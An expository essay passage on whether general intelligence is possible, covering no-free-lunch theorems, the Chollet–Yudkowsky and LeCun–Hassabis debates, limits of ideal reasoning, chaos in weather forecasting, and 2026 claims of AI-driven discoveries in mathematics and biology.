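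Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for proving other results, mainly that an algorithm performs well only to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. He doesn't claim that the world is uniform, but he denies that a critic can escape the theorems just by pointing out that real problems are not all equally likely. The actual distribution must also favour the algorithm, and over all possible distributions, those that favour one algorithm balance those that favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument gives equal weight to every distribution, just as the earlier version gave equal weight to every function, and that Wolpert has not justified either choice.

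Wolpert seems right that, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, mathematics alone can't show that the future will resemble the past. But this doubt also applies to a child or a physicist. If it ruled out generally intelligent machines, it would also show that physicists do no better than people who guess.

A weaker theorem holds without any averaging. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's statement of it, every learning algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This rules out a universal learner and means that every such algorithm has an inductive bias, a set of prior assumptions that suits some situations and not others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms also take as input a model that a person has chosen for the problem, so the assumptions are explicit and can change from one use to the next. The theorem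 does not establish how common or strange the situations are in which a given learner fails.

### Regularity in real data

That depends on what real problems are like, which has to be measured. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use compression to study this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Patterned data can be compressed, which means they have low Kolmogorov complexity, but random data almost never can. Fewer than one in a million random strings of bits, whatever their length, can be shortened by 21 bits or more. The no-free-lunch theorems weight all datasets equally, so almost all the datasets they cover are patternless.

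A plant's records look very different from a random list. If 1% of 10,000 batches were bad, a computer could store the list of good and bad batches in about 1,000 bits, including a short program to unpack it. A random list of 10,000 results has less than a one in 10^2,700 chance of shrinking that much.

Goldblum and colleagues proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if the labels in a large dataset are random, then almost certainly no model of limited size can predict them appreciably better than chance. They then used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including tables and images, and found that most of the labels could be compressed a great deal.

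One experiment used convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed for pictures on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers trained them on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each row into a small image. The networks learned even though neighbouring columns in such tables needn't be related, and the researchers proved limits on the networks' errors that accounted for most of their performance on new data. The researchers attribute this to a general preference for simple patterns, which they also found in the language model GPT-3 and even in untrained language models with random settings.

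This is good evidence that one set of assumptions can work across many unrelated subjects. It doesn't show that an image network predicts airline delays as well as a method designed for tables, and the tables came from problems that people had already thought worth studying. Wolpert objects that attempts to refute his theorems by appealing to a preference for simplicity assume a particular prior. That objection is fair when someone claims to have proved something without assumptions. Goldblum and colleagues instead claim that the datasets people actually collect are far from random, and they tested that claim.

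### Problems that cost too much to solve

Some problems have plenty of structure but are still out of reach. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Computing the hash takes almost no time, but with a secure function nobody knows a better way to recover the file from the hash than guessing. If the file is 256 random bits and the hash is also 256 bits long, guessing can take up to 2^256 trials, or about 10^77. A computer making a billion billion guesses a second would need around 4 × 10^51 years to try them all.

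A tiny program with the answer stored in it would solve this problem at once, outperforming any superintelligence that could fit in the universe. So there are problems on which a trivial specialist outperforms every general system, no matter how much general intelligence improves.

Planning has a similar limit. In a simple form of planning problem, the world consists of facts that are either true or false, and each action changes some of them. A factory with 100 machines, each on or off, has about 10^30 possible states. Goldfeder and colleagues cite 1994 work by Tom Bylander showing that even simple problems of this kind are intractable in the worst case, and 1998 work by Michael Littman and colleagues showing that planning with uncertain outcomes is similarly hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that there's no reason to expect broad generality to take little computation, though they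 grant that planning is often possible in practice.

Like the halting problem, these limits apply to every solver. A code-breaking program cannot reverse a secure hash either, and software designed only for planning faces the same worst cases. People can still manage factories because most machines don't affect most others, so a planner can deal with one part at a time. A broad planner has to find such structure, which can be built into a narrow one. How much of a disadvantage this is probably varies a lot from task to task.

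### From the theorems to "no general intelligence"

The argument against general intelligence usually runs like this:

1. A generally intelligent system would do well at every problem.
2. No system does well at every problem.
3. Human beings are no exception, so human intelligence is specialised.
4. General intelligence therefore doesn't exist, and "artificial general intelligence" describes either something impossible or something that isn't general.

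The theorems support only the statement that no system does well at every problem. The opening statement is a definition that few people who use the term AGI accept, as the earlier survey of definitions showed. The claim that humans are specialised follows easily if "specialised" means "not universal", but it needs evidence if the word means that people can learn only a narrow range of things.

François Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) makes an argument of this kind. An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI system designs better AI systems, which design better ones still, until they far surpass people. Chollet held that the no free lunch theorem establishes "for a fact" that general intelligence doesn't exist. He also argued from observation that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. He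 suggested that a new human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, because it comes with built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. If intelligence is tied to a particular body, environment and upbringing, improving the brain alone can't raise it indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length and answers it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

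Yudkowsky replied with predictions about coins. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It's ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and cannot learn about any other coin. A second rule, known as Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50% and learns. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 5/6. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can also learn that a different coin lands heads 7% of the time. But it misses patterns in the order of the flips. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip with near certainty. Solomonoff's uncomputable method would find any pattern that a short program can produce.

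Each of these predictors does well in a wider range of regular worlds than the one before it. The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to all of them, because none can beat 50% on average over all possible sequences. But learning makes predictions only slightly worse when there is no pattern to find. One way to score a prediction is by its surprise in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. Over 100 flips of a fair coin, always predicting 50% scores 100 bits, and Laplace's rule averages about 102. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, always predicting 50% still scores 100 bits, while Laplace's rule averages about 50.

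Yudkowsky treats whether people could learn to control an octopus body as an open empirical question. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed 73% rule, which can never adjust. Or it might resemble a Laplace learner that starts as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner also starts with an estimate of 73%, but it can still learn. A thousand flips of a 7% coin would bring its estimate down to about 13%, and more flips would lower it further. Yudkowsky thinks that people given a control panel and time to practise could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

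Yudkowsky's main challenge is to ask why Chollet's argument doesn't also rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees. Both species are products of evolution, tied to their bodies and surroundings, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to both. Yet people have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived. They could do so because the Moon has a lot in common with the Earth at a deeper level, such as the charge of an electron. Yudkowsky agrees that people would be helpless in a universe where the past gave no guide to the future.

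This seems to answer the no-free-lunch argument completely. A system can fall short of perfect generality and still be far more general than another. The coin predictors are easy to rank because each can learn roughly what the simpler ones can. Real minds are harder to rank, because two systems may each be able to learn things that the other can't. This hardly matters when comparing people with chimpanzees, because people are so far ahead, but it could matter a great deal when comparing people with machines. And the reply shows only that this theorem doesn't rule out something much more general than a person, not that such a thing is possible.

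### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

The dispute resumed eight years later with more prominent participants. Yann LeCun had been saying for some time that human intelligence is specialised. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for that reason. That December he said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS" and that people's belief in their own generality was an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because human brains are too slow and have too little memory to search through many possible lines of play.

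In his reply, Demis Hassabis accepted that, in practice, the no free lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He distinguished general from universal intelligence on the grounds that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

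The appeal to Turing machines would also make a 1980s home computer a general intelligence, which nobody considers it to be. Given enough time and disks, that computer can run any program, but a person has to write the program first. The hard part of learning is finding the right program from a reasonable amount of data, and being able to run it afterwards doesn't guarantee that. The appeal still has some merit, because a person with pencil and paper can follow written instructions for any calculation, which no chimpanzee has learned to do.

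Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but their main objection is that real people have limited resources. A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a chess program takes a billion small steps to choose a move, which a laptop can do in about a second. Someone carrying out the same steps by hand, one per second, would need 32 years. A person could therefore do anything a chess computer can in principle, but too slowly to play a match.

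They also argue that the space of possible functions is so vast that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of it. They give no figure, but a rough count shows that they are right. Suppose an inspector answers 60 yes-or-no questions about a batch of filters and then accepts or rejects it. There are 2^60, or about 10^18, ways to fill in the form. An arbitrary rule has to specify a decision for each of them, which takes about 10^18 bits. A human brain has something like 10^14 connections between its neurons. Even at 32 bits per connection, it could store only about 3 × 10^15 bits, which is too few for almost all of the possible rules.

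But almost none of these rules would be useful to an inspector. A typical one would accept a batch, reject the next because it had one more scratch, and accept a third with two more. Patternless functions like this also dominate the no-free-lunch average. A rule that people would want, such as rejecting any batch with a crack or with more than three minor faults, can be stated in a sentence. The count also gives practically the same result for every physical system. With 300 questions, an arbitrary rule would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms, so even the largest possible computer could represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the rules. The measure can't show whether people are specialised in any interesting sense, because a person, a chimpanzee and a planet-sized computer all score practically zero on it.

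The chess example is better evidence, because chess is a real task with a clear scale. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, isn't good at chess compared with computers, and they say that writing a program to beat him is no longer particularly hard. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the reverse is true for people. Evolution shaped people for walking, so they are excellent at it and don't notice how difficult it is.

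This shows that human ability is uneven and often far below what is possible. Whether it shows that human *learning* is specialised depends on how good someone has to become before the learning counts. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Nobody evolved to play chess, yet millions of people have learned to play it passably, and people have also learned algebra, surgery and computer programming. The paper also mentions echolocation as something that animals do and people can't do at a high level. Some blind people do learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, though bats are far better at it. People seem able to learn a huge variety of tasks to some degree, but they reach the limits of what is possible in very few.

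Hassabis's point about inventing chess supports that breadth, but he credits "humans" with what many people did over centuries, using writing, tools and one another's ideas. Chollet similarly argued in 2017 that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains. One person raised alone would invent neither chess nor the 747. Still, no group of chimpanzees has come close to inventing either, so something about individual human brains must make such a civilisation possible.

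Goldfeder and colleagues restate no free lunch in terms of energy. A system that spends a finite supply of energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same supply over infinitely many, because each task's share then approaches zero. This is a reasonable objection to a machine that has to be ready for everything in advance. But a general learner only has to learn the tasks it encounters, and some of what it learns from one may help with another.

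### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar argues that universal problem solving is either impossible or just competence within a chosen set of tasks, and he makes a similar argument about learning. No learner does better than another on average when all tasks are weighted equally, so any claim that a system learns "in general" assumes that some tasks matter more or come up more often.

His solution is to define AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks, a distribution that gives the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. A claim that a system "is AGI" is incomplete without all four. The system must also satisfy nine requirements, including breadth, adaptability and transfer from one task to another. Whether a system qualifies depends on the distribution, and the proof is simple. A system that does one task well and another badly can qualify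 if the first is certain to come up, but not if the second is.

Every kind of competence is relative to some set of tasks. A good driver is good on certain roads and in certain conditions, and would fail a test that consisted entirely of driving on a frozen lake, but people can still compare drivers. If one system does at least as well as another on every task in a set, its average is at least as high under every distribution over those tasks. The choice of distribution can reverse their ranking only if each system is better at some of the tasks.

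Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI. His proof for the breadth requirement doesn't establish this, because the theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose that rate is 5% and a system currently fails on 3% of its tasks. The system still qualifies unless a change moves more than 2% of the probability onto tasks it can't do. An arbitrarily small change can disqualify only a system that is already at the threshold.

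Another of Majumdar's theorems concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution of tasks. The least favourable distribution is one in which the system's worst task is certain to come up, so the guaranteed score is the score on that task. A person who can do 999 tasks out of 1,000 but scores zero on the last has a guaranteed score of zero, the same as a chimpanzee that can do none of them. Majumdar rejects worst-case standards because adding one impossible task removes every difference of degree between systems. The dilemma therefore rules out a universal solver but not general learners, as long as the people who make claims about them say which tasks they mean.

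### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about wording. Both accept that no finite system can do well at everything, that people are far from optimal at chess, and that people can learn an impressive range of things. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this range but insist that "general" is the wrong word for it. LeCun told James Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains". He and Hassabis could settle on either "human-level" or "general" without changing their minds about what such a machine could do.

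They do differ about facts. LeCun called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", and he thinks large language models won't lead to it. Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg said in the same month that a "minimal" AGI, able to do many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. No theorem in this section helps decide who is right, because predictions about particular methods and dates depend on how those methods perform.

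How wide a range of environments a single learner can cover with reasonable resources is also a question of fact. The online essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting as they stand, because a system only needs to do well in most environments, not all of them. But it asks what would follow if a stronger theorem were true and intelligence that generalises were very hard to produce. It cites the blind spots that people still have when they work in institutions or with computers as possible signs of this. Such a result would be a serious objection to AGI, but the existing theorems don't provide it.

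The mathematical limits do mean that a learner needs some experience before it can do well at a particular problem, because its prior assumptions can't suit every problem equally. Yudkowsky accepts this in MIRI's reply to Chollet, but points out that the mathematics doesn't determine whether the learner needs three days of experience or thirty years.

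## What reasoning alone can and cannot find out

How much experience a learner needs depends partly on how well it reasons. A careful engineer can learn more from ten firings of a kiln than a careless one learns from a hundred. An omniscient reasoner would need almost no observations and could manage a factory from its floor plan and a single invoice.

### Three kinds of perfect reasoner

Descriptions of such a machine often run together three idealisations: Laplace's demon, logical omniscience and the perfect Bayesian.

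In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of it. It would be uncertain of nothing in the past or the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, quotes his description of this intelligence, which is now called Laplace's demon. The thought experiment is about whether the present fixes the future. Laplace supposes that the demon already knows where everything is, so he leaves open how anyone could learn enough about the present.

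A logically omniscient agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers often assume this in their models of knowledge because it simplifies the models, though no real person comes close. Andrew Wiles finished his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, more than 350 years after Pierre de Fermat stated it. A logically omniscient mathematician would have known the theorem as soon as they accepted the axioms it follows from. They would also know at once which files produce a given hash. They still wouldn't know which kiln runs hot, because that doesn't follow from any axiom.

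The perfect Bayesian extracts all the information in its data. It gives every hypothesis a probability in advance and revises the odds between any two of them by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under hypothesis 1 ÷ probability of the data under hypothesis 2)

Suppose an engineer thinks kilns A and B are equally likely to be the faulty one, then finds a crack that is four times as likely if the fault is in A as if it is in B. The odds become 4 to 1, so there is now an 80% chance that the fault is in A. A perfect Bayesian makes this kind of update without error for every hypothesis it can consider, which generally takes unlimited computing. Solomonoff's method is the version that considers every program. A perfect Bayesian isn't given the facts and has to infer them from evidence, so it is the only one of the three that is relevant to how much a very capable machine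 could learn from very little evidence.

### Physics from a falling apple

The best-known argument that an AGI could learn an enormous amount by reasoning is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in what looks like a binary code. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits. The bits form a grid, and after years of work the leading theory is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. A new grid arrives every ten years, and by the fifth, people can predict almost exactly what they will see. The senders turn out to be not very intelligent beings who live much more slowly than humans and are running the human world as a simulation. Humanity has worked out most of their physics by the time they have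 begun to teach it the word "rock".

Yudkowsky wants the reader to see that people could one day be the slow senders and an AI the fast civilisation. He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank the theory below Newton's. He adds that it might even guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

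He accepts that there is a limit. One more bit of data can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose each hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and hypotheses with a total probability of p predict a 1. If a 1 arrives, the others drop out, and they had a total probability of 1 − p. If a 0 arrives, the loss is p. The expected loss is therefore

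p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is at most one half. A bit that could equally well go either way removes half the probability, while a bit that the reasoner was already 99% sure of removes only about 2% on average. Twenty ideal bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million.

This limit allows a great deal. An uncompressed colour frame from a basic webcam contains about 7.4 million bits. Yudkowsky has put the complexity of the laws of physics at about 500 bits, according to a commenter on the main published reply. If every bit in the frame were informative about physics, one frame would be far more than enough to identify those laws.

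### Hypotheses that predict the same data

In reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues among other things that raw bits can contain almost no useful information. In a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than a toy one. Similarly, a few frames of video may show that an apple falls with constant acceleration, but the two-thousandth frame adds very little.

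If two hypotheses give the same probability to the data, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so the data don't change the odds between them. A better reasoner can notice a difference in the hypotheses' predictions that others have missed, but if there is no difference, even a better reasoner can't use the data to choose between them.

Many theories predict the same three frames. The Earth might be pulling the apple, the camera might be aboard a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or things might naturally accelerate downwards. The spaceship is especially hard to rule out, because general relativity itself implies that someone in a small closed room can't tell steady acceleration from gravity.

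In Newton's theory, the apple's acceleration is not quite constant, because the Earth's pull grows as the apple gets closer. Over a fall of one metre, this changes the apple's position by about 0.05 micrometres. If the webcam's picture is 1,000 pixels high and covers a metre, that is one twenty-thousandth of a pixel.

Filming two apples wouldn't help either. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. Even in perfectly still air, each apple would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The essay's own figure is ten times smaller because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass.) Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms,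 a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even harder to get, and included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

Commenters on the essay defended parts of the original claim. One argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to someone fluent in the right mathematics, so a reasoner would have no reason to treat Newton's as the default. titotal answered that Einstein's theory looks natural to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the speed of light, which three frames don't reveal. Another commenter pointed out that a full hypothesis has to explain the pixels, so it must describe a camera, a planet and apples as well as a law of gravity. Describing those objects would take far more bits than describing the law, so a reasoner that favours short descriptions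 overall might accept stranger physics if that made the camera simpler to describe. A third thought a gigabyte of video might plausibly be enough for an ideal reasoner, but nobody in the exchange calculated the amount needed.

The three-frame claim is true but uninteresting in one sense, because a reasoner that considers every simple theory has general relativity on its list before it sees anything. It would discover the theory from the frames only if they raised the theory's probability relative to its rivals. They don't for the rivals above, so the claim seems wrong in that sense. But the story's broader point still holds, because people do leave a great deal of information unused. For example, astronomers now detect planets around other stars from a slight, regular dimming of the starlight. That information had always been reaching the Earth, but interpreting it required a lot of physics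 learned by experiment.

### Chaos and better measurement

In chaotic systems, the missing data may be impossible to collect. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Laplace's demon could still predict such a system because it knows the state exactly, but predictions based on measurements will eventually fail. Heninger and Johnson use this to argue that even unlimited intelligence could not do well at some tasks.

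Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. The forecast stays useful for

2 days × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

If the starting error is 1/32 of what users can tolerate, it can double five times before the forecast becomes useless, which takes ten days. Measurements 1,000 times better allow about ten more doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so add about 20 days. Another 1,000-fold improvement adds only about 20 more. Extending the forecast by a full year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times better, which no instrument made of atoms could provide. Better reasoning can remove mistakes in the forecaster's model, but it can't make the measurements more precise.

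For weather, even this sum is probably too optimistic. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors in small things grow faster than errors in large ones. Errors in the position of a large storm system double in about three days, those in single clouds double sooner, and those in eddies within the clouds sooner still. Suppose a model forecasts seven days ahead and its owners halve the size of its grid boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, this adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and an infinite series of halvings brings the total to 14 days. On this account, the limit is about two weeks unless the measurements are perfect.

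In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested this by cutting the uncertainty about the starting weather to a thousandth of its usual size. In a conventional physics-based model, the tiny differences grew quickly around storms and affected even planet-sized weather patterns after about two weeks. None of the six AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a limit, and others showed one only because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor.

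Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had later happened. Across 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. Some skill lasted more than 30 days, which seems to break the limit. But they needed to know the later weather to find those starting conditions, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast.

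The adjustments may have corrected flaws in GraphCast as well as errors about the atmosphere. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. That narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, so some of the corrections probably did bring the starting conditions closer to the real atmosphere. Even so, experiments on a model that lacks the butterfly effect can't show that the atmosphere lacks it.

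AI weather models also show the risk of declaring limits too early. People correctly believed that nobody could track every eddy, but they underestimated how much a forecaster could do without tracking them. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years and outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. The researchers propose that this is possible because the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn how those motions usually affect the large-scale weather without following each one, and avoid the rapid growth of small errors. In support of this, they found that Pangu-Weather's useful range was 9.3 days with the version that advances 24 hours at a time,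 but only 2.0 days with the one-hour version.

A capable planner can also avoid depending on predictions that nobody can make. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. A factory manager who can't forecast next month's storms can still learn how often storms delay deliveries, and keep enough clay in the shed. A related post, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, says that good players keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes unpredictable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a good adviser would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

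It is unclear how much of human life is chaotic in this way. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is unsettled whether this makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable, and whether such unpredictability would make AI any safer.

### The need for experiments

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against the world, and that running an algorithm faster doesn't replace the tests. He adds that absorbing everything on the internet wouldn't make a machine omniscient, because even a huge amount of data is finite.

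In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more detailed list of what limits the returns to extra intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but few new measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much further ahead than people can now. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow progress, and physical limits such as the speed of light can't be changed.

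Amodei expects most of these obstacles, apart from the laws of physics, to weaken over time as capable systems find ways around them, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal studies. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which is far faster than the current pace but still years longer than an omniscient reasoner would need.

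Pinker is surely right that knowledge of the world requires tests, but his argument doesn't establish how many, and the number depends heavily on who designs them. Suppose one of 1,024 sacks of clay is contaminated, even a pinch from it spoils any filter, and firing a test filter takes a day. An engineer who tests one sack a day will need about 512 days on average. A better engineer makes a filter from a mixture of half the sacks to learn which half contains the bad one, then keeps halving the remaining sacks in the same way and finds it in ten days.

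With ten kilns, the engineer can find the bad sack even faster by numbering the sacks from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits. Each kiln is assigned a different digit position and fires a mixture of all the sacks that have a 1 there. After a day, the spoiled batches show which digits of the bad sack's number are 1, and the rest are 0. Good reasoning has cut the wait from well over a year to a day. But no plan using pass-or-fail firings can guarantee the answer with fewer than ten firings, because nine have only 512 possible outcomes and there are 1,024 sacks.

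Simulations can replace some experiments, but only where people already know the relevant laws well enough to program them. An engineer can simulate heat flow in a new kiln because others have measured how heat moves through brick. If the program contains a wrong law, its results will follow from that law no matter how many times the engineer runs it. titotal illustrated this with a trick in which the essay's pictures of an apple and grass were computer graphics, made by software whose relevant code contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

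Machines have also found regularities in existing measurements. Commenters on *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* discuss two early systems, one at Cornell and a robot scientist called Adam. One commenter expected more from a superintelligence because these systems made simple discoveries quickly. But one of them was given the positions and velocities of objects, which are easier to process than video, according to a description quoted there. People had therefore already decided which quantities mattered, and that may be a large part of the work.

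### A proof and an enzyme

Two announcements from the autumn of 2026 show how much the need for experiments varies between fields. In mathematics, a system can produce a proof and check it entirely on a computer. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Many of the manuscripts came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

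The release followed OpenAI's claim in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked together and produced a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in these equations. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. None of this required a physical experiment. Weather models approximate the same equations, but the proof adds no measurements of today's wind, so it doesn't make next month's weather any easier to forecast.

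The Navier–Stokes proof had not been independently verified when OpenAI announced it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct but had learned very little from it. The results in the larger release are less certain. Mint reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two others, and revised 14 more. Nobody found a mistake in the rest that quickly, but that does not mean they have been verified. A Lean check is strong evidence that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the paper claims and whether the result is important.

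They also have to judge whether it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions already in the literature that the keeper of the problem list had missed, which is a useful way to exploit existing knowledge but isn't a discovery.

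The other announcement came from Anthropic on 23 September. About 950 agents running its Claude model searched DNA databases for 21 hours, looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a protein of unknown function. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave only high-level direction.

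The computer search produced a promising lead, but people had to do the laboratory work. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that Anthropic's scientists built the system and confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. That shows the repeats are active, but not that the system edits genes, so the headline goes well beyond the evidence. Anthropic released the results before other scientists reviewed them.

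The claim of novelty is also narrower than it first sounded. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic presented the larger system around it as new, including the repeats and the extra protein. A group at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

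A Copenhagen group says it had made the same finding earlier. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched his team's work, which they had been sharing with Claude. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, names him as Mestre and says his team had studied the system for four years without publishing. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had partly drawn on his team's research. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' inputs and that its biology team had no access to records of those inputs.

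Outsiders can't easily settle that question because they can't inspect the training data. If Anthropic is right, the agents found in 21 hours something that specialists had been studying for years, which would be good evidence that an AI can get far more from existing data than people usually do. But the agents depended on decades of DNA sequencing by other people. Anthropic still says the biological system's function is unknown, and finding out what it does for the viruses that carry it will probably take more experiments.

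## Intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills

If knowledge of the world takes experience, a natural way to compare two learners is by how much experience each needs. Chollet (2019) built a theory of intelligence on that comparison in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

Chollet first distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a particular task, from intelligence, the process that produces skills. The two are easy to confuse because they go together in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who could learn chess could probably have learned many other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its programmers did most of the thinking. Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry a mathematical proof. He concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless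 the task is to learn many unfamiliar tasks.

### Buying skill with knowledge or data

In Chollet's terms, developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge into a system, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by training it on data. Training looks more like learning, but he argues that the resulting skill can be just as uninformative about the system's intelligence.

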